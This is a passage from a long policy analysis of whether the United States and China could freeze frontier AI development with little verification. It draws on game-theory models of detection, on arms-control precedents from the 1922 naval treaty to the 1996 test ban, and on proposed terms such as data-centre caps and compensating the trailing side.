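Here λ (lambda) is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ (tau) is the chance that the other side, watching from outside, detects an unsuccessful attempt. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, B is what the cheater would gain from its new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. The agreement requires a lower chance of detection when the two sides value it more. If λ is 0.1, B is 20 and k is 0.5, the required chance is 22% when S is 5 and only 6% when S is 10.

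That result is hopeful for AI, because avoiding a catastrophe could save a great deal. But the model assumes that everyone finds out as soon as secret arming succeeds. A newly finished AI system could stay hidden for some time, so a freeze would depend more on early detection.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the same trade-off to AI inspections. To check a training run, inspectors might ask for records of chips, network traffic and the run itself. From these they could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how its best lab trains models. A freeze in place adds another difficulty, because anything Chinese inspectors learned about American training methods would be a form of diffusion and would help China close the gap that the freeze was meant to preserve.

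Daley's main contribution is showing how these problems make each other worse. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves the other side unsure whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of espionage. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data.

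Technical experts can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

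The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how mixing civilian and military uses affects the prospects for cooperation, and Daley uses this work to compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and serves one purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre is as visible as a silo but has nearly as many uses as a fermenter. Washington and Beijing could therefore easily agree on where the data centres are and still be unable to agree on access to them.

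The cycle that Daley describes isn't inevitable. Coe and Vaynman find that the Cold War superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where both thought the risk to their security was fairly small. In a 2026 book, Vaynman writes that political change at home, such as a new leader, can also open the way to an agreement. States that used to rely on informal understandings may then choose an agreement with light monitoring, while those that expect deception may risk one with intensive verification. The United States and China look more like the second kind, which makes a lasting agreement based on outside observation alone less likely.

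### What agreed verification would add

Agreed verification would mainly show what known data centres are doing, which is where outside observation is weakest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale use of AI chips. Three rely on equipment: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper describes only intelligence as something a state might be able to do without its rival's cooperation.

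Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with fairly little preparation. Monitoring equipment is further off, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around it until researchers solve many technical problems. Even good equipment would cover only the chips it was attached to, so the two countries would still have to search for hidden clusters when the agreement began and track new chips afterwards.

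Daley would also require "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what the other side has learned. That would address the fear of espionage, but nobody has shown that it can work against a determined government.

Researchers from the two countries have started to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November and written by a group that includes Chinese and Western experts, discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each side can check. It sets out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that some methods are more mature than others. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its new AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare such measures.

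*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes verification as indispensable to any agreement that slows AI development. That may be too strong for a short freeze, because Gan's baseline requires little detection at first, but it becomes more convincing the longer a freeze has to last. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and could spend some of that on monitoring. If outside observation already produced one discovery every 24 months, inspections that added one every 20 months would deter the follower almost to the end of a 36-month freeze. From about month 32, the follower would have too little time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. The inspections would cost each country about 1.3, so both would still gain slightly from the agreement.

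## How did earlier limits with little or no verification fare?

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty for some 15 years before either let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. Fifty years before the first of those treaties, the leading naval powers limited their battleships without any inspectors. These agreements and a few others show how rivals behaved when they had to rely on spies, satellites and newspapers. This section compares who was behind in each case, what the agreement froze, what each side could see, and what happened.

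### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned large fleets of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan was behind and expected to fall further behind. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt to capital-ship building and a fixed tonnage ratio of 10:10:6, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopaedia of the war. Japanese naval planners wanted at least seven-tenths of American strength.

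Japan settled for six-tenths because its leaders thought a race would leave it with less. Costlow (2022), an analyst sceptical of arms control, quotes naval officials in Tokyo who advised that "the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically". Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, had already concluded that Japan could not complete his own building plan. He told colleagues that Japan would benefit from keeping the United States and Britain tied to the ratio. A follower in AI that expects the gap to grow would reason the same way.

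In exchange, Katō also obtained a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups. An American fleet crossing the ocean would therefore have no strong base there. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that this gave Japan dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes gave up little by agreeing, because he expected Congress to refuse the money for such bases anyway.

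The final text, the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It was a reduction as well as a freeze. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons.

The members sent each other the dimensions and building dates of new ships, and otherwise checked what they could from outside. Munson describes how American naval attachés in Tokyo relied heavily on published material. A battleship takes years to build in a large dockyard, so an extra one would have been very hard to hide. A ship's weight was harder to judge. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers, built under a later treaty, at 8,500 tons. They actually displaced about 11,000 tons, and the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence (1942) estimated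 14,000.

The limits on capital ships held while the treaty was in force. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the members scrapped ships exactly as the treaty required and cut their naval budgets. But they kept competing in cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, which the treaty allowed in any number, and Japan took the lead in designing them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those cruisers too. It allowed Japan almost 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers.

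The unequal ratio split the Japanese navy. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition among officers of the Naval General Staff. Weeks after Prime Minister Hamaguchi won approval for the London treaty, a nationalist shot him, and he later died of his wounds. By 1934 opponents of the limits had prevailed, and Japan demanded a "common upper limit" for the three largest navies in place of the unequal ratio.

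The United States and Britain refused. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, Hull (1934), then US Secretary of State, argued that nations should have equal security, which did not require equal armaments. Japan left openly, giving notice on 29 December 1934 and remaining bound until the end of 1936. By then it had accepted second-class status for about 14 years.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

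Under the looser test moratorium, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, explained in his memoirs that he had kept inspectors out because they would have discovered that the Soviet Union was behind (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

The 1958 nuclear testing moratorium stopped explosions but not other weapons work. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried through last-minute tests before talks opened on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union conducted two more in early November. Eisenhower (1958) protested in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, but the United States did not resume testing. A year later, he let the formal pledge lapse. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration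 of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said the United States considered itself free to test again, but would announce it first and would continue its research and laboratory experiments. American scientists at Los Alamos then secretly conducted about three dozen experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT.

Rivals could easily detect a large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but they might mistake a small underground one for an earthquake. In 1958 experts from both sides agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Nobody built the network. The United States and Britain instead promised to hold off testing as long as their own monitoring detected no Soviet explosion, according to Time.

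Time reported that by late 1959, American scientists had recalculated the data from one of their own tests and concluded that they could not accurately detect underground explosions below 20 kilotons, about the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Burr and Montford note that the new data had exaggerated the difficulty. The US government therefore believed for a time that it could miss a test of that size, but it still kept to the nuclear testing moratorium.

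The halt lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a State Department intelligence estimate written within a week, judged that Moscow had probably decided to resume in late July, but had been preparing its test sites for many months in case it needed them. The estimate left open whether the Soviets had also tested in secret. The United States began underground tests two weeks after the Soviets resumed, but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

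The moratorium therefore delayed many tests but did not prevent them, and the side that chose when to end it had a head start. Under an AI freeze, a government could similarly keep its promise while preparing data, code and chips for a planned restart.

The permanent treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests that each country could detect for itself: those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Testing moved underground and became routine there.

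### The freeze on missile launchers in 1972

The Interim Agreement of May 1972, from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), is the closest precedent for a freeze in place. For five years, it barred both superpowers from starting to build additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. They could add submarine launchers only by retiring older launchers, up to limits of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

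Which side was behind depended on the measure. The Soviet Union had more launchers, but the United States had more bombers and more than twice as many warheads. The United States was also fitting its missiles with several warheads that could strike separate targets, which the Soviet Union had not yet tested. President Nixon accepted fewer launchers because the United States had no programme to build more, while the Soviet force was growing quickly. Congress disliked the unequal numbers and asked that any future treaty not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

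| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,600 |
| Maximum submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Strategic warheads and bombs, 1972 | roughly 5,700 | roughly 2,500 |
| Strategic warheads and bombs, late 1977 | roughly 9,000 | roughly 4,000 |

Each government used satellites to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them. Analysts could count missile silos and watch submarines under construction, but they could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

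Both sides largely observed the launcher freeze. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted missing a deadline to dismantle 41 old launchers. It agreed not to begin sea trials of more replacement submarines until it had finished, and it kept that promise. The agreement expired in October 1977, but both governments announced that they would continue to respect it while negotiating a successor.

The number of warheads rose sharply while the number of land-based launchers hardly changed, and the American lead in warheads grew from about 3,200 to 5,000. The Soviet Union replaced many of its older missiles with the larger SS-19, which carried six warheads. American officials had hoped to prevent this by restricting "heavy" missiles, but the two sides had never agreed on how large a heavy missile was.

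A limit on large AI training runs could fail in much the same way. Both countries could comply with it while better algorithms made each permitted run more productive, just as extra warheads made each permitted launcher more destructive.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling a whole class of weapons, but set up no inspections. A member that suspected another of breaking the ban could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

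The United States had been ahead in the 1960s, but Nixon ended its weapons programme in November 1969, before the convention existed, largely because the weapons had little military value for a country with a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union was behind, especially in molecular biology, and used the years after 1972 to try to catch up. It created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States could not prove that it had stopped.

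Weapons plants could pass for vaccine factories in satellite images. The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when the head of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992, which Finke notes was a rare case of a party admitting it had broken such a treaty.

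Detection was much slower than a freeze on AI would require. In Gan's baseline, deterring a breakout at the start of a freeze requires one discovery every 31 months on average. Western governments took about seven years after the signing to find strong evidence of Soviet cheating, and another ten to establish its scale.

Biopreparat's history also suggests that the earlier illustration was too optimistic about how often secret programmes leak. If Biopreparat had an average of only 10,000 staff between 1973 and 1989, and one of them exposed it, there was one exposure per 160,000 person-years, whereas the illustration assumed one per 1,000. Many of the staff did not know the full purpose of their work, and the Soviet Union was far more closed than China is today, so the rate for an AI programme is probably between the two. Even so, a large secret programme in an authoritarian state can clearly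 go many years without a decisive leak.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar promises on 5 October, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. These promises were made without a treaty, data exchange or inspections.

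The Soviet Union had more of these weapons, but it was falling apart, and Bush worried about who would end up controlling them. American commanders had little use left for nuclear artillery shells in Europe. Each country therefore gave up weapons it had good reasons to get rid of, and neither could have gained much by secretly keeping a few hundred more.

Outsiders could see some of the withdrawals, such as the removal of missiles from bases in Germany, but they could not count warheads in Russian storage bunkers or confirm their destruction. By one common estimate, the two countries took up to 17,000 tactical weapons out of deployment. The United States completed its main withdrawals by mid-1992. Russia brought the warheads home from the other Soviet republics, but American officials later complained that it had not kept all its promises to eliminate them. Russia still has far more tactical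 weapons than the United States.

Governments made the promises quickly and took a great many weapons out of use, but a lasting dispute followed about what remained. An AI freeze would be a harder test of unverified promises, because each government would be giving up something it still wanted.

### China's signature of the test ban in 1996

China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest example of a country accepting a freeze while far behind. By 1996 China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. A permanent ban would preserve that difference in experience. The United States also had better computers for simulating explosions without testing.

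The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped nuclear testing by the end of 1992, but China continued until 29 July 1996 so that it could finish developing smaller, more modern warheads. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature. Refusing would have isolated China, and the ban still allowed it to build more warheads using designs it had already tested. China has since greatly enlarged its arsenal without any publicly confirmed nuclear test.

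The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had a better technical basis for monitoring than the 1958 moratorium. Daley explains that an international group of scientists had spent two decades developing and testing ideas that the treaty's verification system later used. But the treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so nobody can demand the on-site inspections it provides for. Its worldwide monitoring stations operate anyway, and would very probably detect a sizeable explosion but could miss an extremely small one. In 2020, the US State Department raised concerns about activity at China's test site.

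A follower may therefore accept staying behind permanently in one activity if it has already learned what it needs and can keep growing in other ways. An AI freeze in place would be less attractive because it would stop all improvement. The precedent also suggests that China might want to finish its most important training runs before signing. Both sides could speed up during a long negotiation for the same reason.

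### The argument over a nuclear freeze in the 1980s

In 1980, the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea became a mass movement. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives voted 278 to 149 for a resolution supporting a mutual and verifiable freeze.

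President Reagan opposed the proposed nuclear freeze because he thought the United States was behind. The Soviet Union had larger and more numerous land-based missiles, and it had deployed hundreds of modern SS-20 missiles within range of Europe. NATO's missiles to counter them were not due until the end of 1983. A freeze would have kept the SS-20s in place and stopped the NATO deployment. In March 1983, Reagan called the freeze "a very dangerous fraud" and argued that it would remove the Soviet Union's incentive to negotiate reductions.

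Supporters replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall. The United States had more strategic warheads, better bombers and quieter submarines, and either country could destroy the other several times over. They also thought a complete halt would be easier to check than a partial limit, because any test flight of a new missile would be a violation. They feared that the next generation of accurate missiles would tempt both sides to strike first.

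The Senate rejected a freeze in October 1983, and NATO began its deployment the following month. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to allow inspections. Supporters of Reagan's policy say this vindicated the refusal to freeze. But the agreement also depended on Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and was much more willing to make concessions than his predecessors. It is hard to know whether the two countries would have eliminated the missiles without NATO's deployment.

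Gorbachev had also halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but it kept testing. The Soviet government ended its halt on 5 February 1987 and tested again three weeks later, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The dispute shows how hard it can be to agree on who is behind. Reagan counted large land-based missiles, and his critics counted warheads and submarines. Negotiators on AI would face the same problem if China compared its robots and factories with America's while the United States compared frontier models.

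### The case against signing anything

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, uses two of these cases to argue that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI but sign no limits. The naval treaty is its example of a country leaving openly and building as it liked, after its former partners had organised their fleets around the limits. The biological weapons ban is its example of a country staying in and cheating. R Street argues that both agreements failed because compliance was hard to verify and violations had few consequences, and that both problems are severe for AI.

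The naval treaty does not fit this explanation well. Its members could count each other's battleships, and the capital-ship limits held until Japan announced it was leaving. R Street writes that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction, but the treaty bound Japan for two more years. Japan laid down the first of its giant Yamato-class battleships only in 1937. It concealed their size, but according to NavWeaps, the US naval attaché in Tokyo had reported in 1936 that Japan had designs for ships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. Verification could not have stopped Japan from lawfully leaving a treaty it no longer wanted.

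Costlow makes a stronger case against the treaty. Congress and the British government hesitated to build even the ships they were allowed because they expected further naval agreements. They also rearmed slowly after Japan turned against the limits. In September 1941, Japanese leaders calculated that the American navy would overtake theirs after the autumn of 1942, which gave them a reason to attack before then. An AI freeze could have a similar effect if companies dispersed their research teams and governments stopped preparing to restart.

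However, the treaty did not stop the United States from building up to its limits. President Roosevelt persuaded Congress in 1934 to authorise more than a hundred ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's history argues that the limits helped the United States, because American admirals who had to manage without forward bases developed better aircraft carriers and submarines. Their Japanese counterparts spent heavily on huge battleships. Finke also counts the naval treaty as a relative success. On balance, the slow response to Japan's departure seems to have done more harm than the limits.

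R Street's example of the biological weapons ban is stronger. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale for years, and other countries could do little to detect it. But honest members lost less than the comparison suggests. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty, for its own reasons, and Soviet cheating never overturned the balance of power. A country that stopped developing frontier AI would give up something far more valuable.

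R Street also claims that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since a model's parameter count is a poor measure of its ability. This is true of parameters, but negotiators would be more likely to count chips, power supply or training compute, and a large data centre is at least as visible as a shipyard. Tonnage was an imperfect measure too, because it did not capture the growing importance of aircraft. But it remained a fair guide to a battleship's strength for years, whereas AI algorithms can change the value of a chip within months.

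The agreements that R Street leaves out weaken its general rule. The SALT I freeze held because both sides could see the launchers, and the 1991 withdrawals mostly held because both sides wanted to get rid of the weapons. But these successes may make unverified agreements look safer than they are, because governments chose to limit what they could see or did not badly need. They left out underground tests in 1963 and warheads in 1972 because those were harder to limit. The record supports a limit on very large training runs or data centres much better than it supports an unverified ban on AI research, which would be closer to the biological weapons ban.

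### How the cases compare

| Case | Who was behind | What stopped | What rivals could see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Japan | Growth in capital ships and Pacific bases | Ships and shipyards; weight less clearly | Held until 1936; competition moved to cruisers; Japan left openly |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Soviet Union | Nuclear tests | Large explosions, but not all small underground ones | Lasted nearly three years, then ended suddenly |
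| SALT I, 1972 | United States in launchers, Soviet Union in warheads | Additional missile launchers | Silos and submarines, but not warheads | Launcher freeze held; warheads multiplied |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Soviet Union | All work on biological weapons, on paper | Very little | Soviet Union cheated for about two decades |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | United States in number of tactical weapons | Deployment of most tactical nuclear weapons | Some withdrawals, but not storage or destruction | Mostly carried out; doubts about Russia remain |
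| Test ban, 1996 | China | Nuclear tests | All but very small explosions | China signed after a final series of tests; no confirmed test since |
| Proposed freeze, 1980s | Disputed | Nothing, because governments did not adopt it | Missile tests and deployments, but production less clearly | NATO deployed new missiles; a treaty with inspections followed in 1987 |

In most of these cases, a country that broke the agreement still had to make or keep a large number of physical weapons. A navy that stole the plans for a battleship still needed steel, a shipyard and several years to build it. The owner of a trained AI model, by contrast, can copy it to other data centres within hours. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning. Reversing the violation would also be harder. American satellites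 could confirm that the Soviet Union had dismantled its 41 old launchers, but they could not confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model.

Countries that fell behind in these earlier contests could also recover. The United States outbuilt Japan during the Second World War, and in September 1961 it resumed nuclear testing about two weeks after the Soviet Union did. A moderate nuclear lead did not protect either superpower from destruction, so neither had to fear that one violation would decide the contest. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on this shared vulnerability, and that an AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly offers no comparable basis for restraint.

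Nobody knows whether an AI lead would last that long. If rivals can still copy a leader's advances within a year or so, as Chinese companies have done since 2023, an undetected violation would do damage but rivals could recover, and the naval and missile agreements would be useful precedents. But if a violator could gain permanent control, even a freeze that held as well as SALT I might be too risky, because one successful violation could outweigh decades of compliance.

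## Which terms would make a freeze depend less on verification?

Negotiators who cannot get inspectors can still choose terms that make cheating slower, less rewarding or easier to spot. They can limit what is easiest to detect by satellite, end the freeze before a secret programme has time to succeed, share safety research, or give the trailing side something in return for staying behind. Each term has drawbacks, and some conflict with others.

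### Capping the construction of data centres

Data centre construction is the easiest activity for rivals to see. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (Continuations, 2026), the investor Albert Wenger proposed that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each could build. He argues that self-improving AI will need enormous additions of computing capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. He also thinks AI companies would benefit, because their customers are years away from absorbing what current models can do and no company can slow down alone.

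Wenger's full plan borrows from nuclear non-proliferation. States would declare their largest sites, account for their chips as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material, and admit inspectors. But the cap on construction would partly work without inspectors, because gigawatt-sized sites are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. NIPP objects to applying arms-control methods that count and cap weapons to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over inputs such as chips, factories and talent. The construction cap partly answers this objection because it limits one of those inputs.

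Stopping the growth of computing power would help a freeze in place mainly by lengthening the response window. In Gan's model, the window shrinks from 12 months to under six in two years because computing power keeps doubling. If computing power stopped growing on the day the freeze began, the window in the model would be about 15 months for as long as the freeze lasted. One discovery every 39 months on average would then deter a follower at any date.

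Tom Davidson makes a related argument in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He uses an estimate that ten times as much compute makes a runaway cycle of AI improving AI about five times as fast. On that estimate, if compute grew a hundredfold during a pause that then collapsed, the race that followed would run about 25 times as fast as if nobody had paused. Davidson therefore leans towards halting hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that don't.

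A construction cap would not cover existing computers. American labs could go on training new models with the chips they already have, and a cheat could divert chips from its customers to secret training. A follower that doubled the computing power of its secret programme this way would cut the 15-month window to under 13. Owners could also put better chips in old buildings. Huawei's site at Horinger has about half as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as a site full of H100s would, so China could roughly double its capacity there without using more electricity. A state could also split a gigawatt of capacity among a hundred 10-megawatt sites, each close to the smallest size outsiders can detect.

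Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of three to nine a year. Even a complete halt to new computing power would only slow the combined growth from 12- to 36-fold a year to three- to ninefold. A government that secretly stockpiled better methods would also shorten the response window, much as buying more chips would. The cap therefore works best alongside a ban on very large training runs.

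Some people would restrict hardware much more severely. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan, one contributor suggested letting algorithms advance while governments heavily restrict the supply of chips, and guessed that this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Another reader wanted to destroy the most advanced chip factories and their equipment, which would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as the plan, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then be much more valuable to a cheater.

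### Ending the freeze before cheating pays

A freeze with a fixed end date gives a cheat less time. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If the freeze lasts a year and the leader restarts immediately afterward, the follower can catch up but not get ahead, even if nobody detects the cheating. At worst, the leader loses its lead, as it would under a one-year common ceiling. The follower gets similar protection if the leader would need at least 12 months of full-speed work to achieve a decisive breakout.

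With some detection, the freeze can last longer. At a detection rate of one discovery every 24 months, the risk of exposure deters the follower from breaking the freeze until about month 10. In a 19-month freeze, that leaves it about nine months, slightly less than it needs to catch up. The longest workable freeze is about 15 months if the leader's growing computing power also speeds up its own breakout. Gan does not calculate these lengths, but they follow from the model's equations.

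Renewing the freeze is harder. After a year, computing power has quadrupled and the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so a second term that required no detection would have to be shorter than 8.6 months. A third would have to last about six and a half months. If computing power were fixed, each term could last 15 months. But neither side should be able to count on renewal, because a follower that had cheated throughout the first term would overtake the leader soon after the second began. It would be safer for the freeze to lapse unless both governments renewed it.

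Finke recommends a much longer agreement of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties still couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction started would be free to train again by the time the outsider was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

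Between the United States and China, the clause would mainly give a worried government a legal alternative to cheating. Finke expects violations to become more likely when a treaty leaves states too little freedom to change their minds. Four months' notice should also give the other side enough time to reassemble its teams and restart. But a government could prepare in secret before giving notice, as the Soviet Union prepared its test sites in 1961.

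A known end date creates the same temptation. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last part of the agreement preparing for a burst of development. They could stockpile chips, collect data and design their next training runs without breaking a ban on training. In Gan's model, compute growth alone would let research restart at twice its former speed after a one-year pause. Negotiators could ban such preparations too, but most would be invisible from outside, so the freeze would depend more on verification. A cap on new data centres would at least limit the largest and most visible preparations.

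### Sharing safety research

Safety research can help an agreement last because it makes cooperation more valuable. Gan asks how long two countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. Neither will spend more than it gains from cooperating. At Gan's prices, that amount pays for enough monitoring to make one discovery every 18 months, which deters a breakout as long as the response window is at least 6.9 months. The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and the model cannot support the agreement after that.

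In the simulations, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's speed. If it learned as fast as the leader throughout a 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk from cooperation in the simple game. Each country then gets 2.6 from cooperating instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and monitoring is worth more. A 5.4-month window is then enough, and the last supportable date moves to month 25.5.

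The change would help even without paid monitoring. If outside observation produced one discovery every 24 months, it would deter the follower until between months 15 and 16, compared with month 10 without the change. In both cases, though, each country has to do the research and believe that the other is doing it.

If nobody can check, either government can promise a safety programme and spend less on it than promised. Cooperation is then as dangerous as before, and the last supportable date returns to month 18.9. A country that believed a false promise could also restart its own development too early because it overestimated how prepared its rival was.

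An exemption for safety work might even help cheats, because training a model to resist misuse takes the same chips and staff as making it more capable. A rival watching a data centre from outside could not tell which was happening. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) would allow safety training only if it does not greatly increase general ability, but relies on inspectors to measure the increase.

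Publishing the results would avoid part of this problem, because a researcher in Beijing can test a published American method without trusting Washington. In one set of Gan's simulations, where both countries eventually complete their programmes, the chance of catastrophe is 94% if the leader pauses alone to work on safety, but 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Publishing would not reveal whether the other side uses the methods, and some of them would also make its models more capable. The gain in safety still seems worth losing a small part of the lead.

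### Compensating the trailing side

The follower may refuse a freeze that gives it nothing, or sign and then cheat. The leader can offer it a ceiling above its current level, more chips, or access to the leader's own models. Each of these makes the freeze more attractive by narrowing some part of the gap between the two countries.

| Offer | What happens to the gap | What the leader gives up |
|---|---|---|
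| A common ceiling at the leader's level | Closes in about a year | Its lead, and the warning time that comes with it |
| Easier access to chips | Ability stays capped, but the gap in computing power narrows | Part of the response window, and some of its advantage after the freeze |
| Use of the leader's models on the leader's computers | Narrows in everyday use | Exclusive use, and some protection against distillation |
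| Copies of the leader's models | Closes at once | Its whole lead in models |

Under a common ceiling, the follower no longer has to stay behind permanently. But once the two countries are equal, either can get ahead as soon as it starts cheating. Gan finds that no amount of monitoring deters a breakout between equals if any lead is decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if it takes only six months, the agreement cannot begin.

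Easing chip controls on China would shorten the window. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so doubling China's chips on the first day has the same effect as letting the freeze run for six months, and it cuts the window from 12 months to 10.3. Quadrupling them would cut it to 8.6, though the leading American labs would still have about four times the computing power of the Chinese ones. A small concession on chips might be worth making in exchange for China's signature, but it would conflict with a cap on data centres.

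*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries share the models themselves. Goldstein and Salib consider AI disarmament a nonstarter because the civilian benefits of AI are too great to give up. Since copying a model costs almost nothing, the leader could instead share its model and close the gap immediately, leaving neither country with a decisive advantage. But the leader could also share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

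Their solution is to merge leading labs from both countries into one better than any competitor, and to divide the computing power for running its models roughly equally. That would make a secret rival harder to staff and pay for, but it would not rule one out. A more cautious version would let China use the leader's models for research and business through American data centres, and the United States could cut off the service if it found cheating. China would be unlikely to trust the service with anything sensitive.

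Compensating the follower can also protect the leader, because a follower with little to lose is hard to deter. In Gan's model, if the leader has 60% of strategic control whenever neither side breaks out, the last supportable date is month 2.9. An even division moves that date to month 18.9, and giving the follower 55% moves it to month 25.7. The best compensation would therefore give the follower more influence or wealth without helping it develop AI faster. The 1922 freeze on Pacific bases did something similar for Japan. Trade concessions or an equal say in when the freeze ends might do the same for China.

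### Plan A, the fully verified alternative

The AI Futures Project took nearly the opposite approach in Plan A, published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it rests on buying time, making AI research transparent, spreading AI widely and keeping progress reversible.

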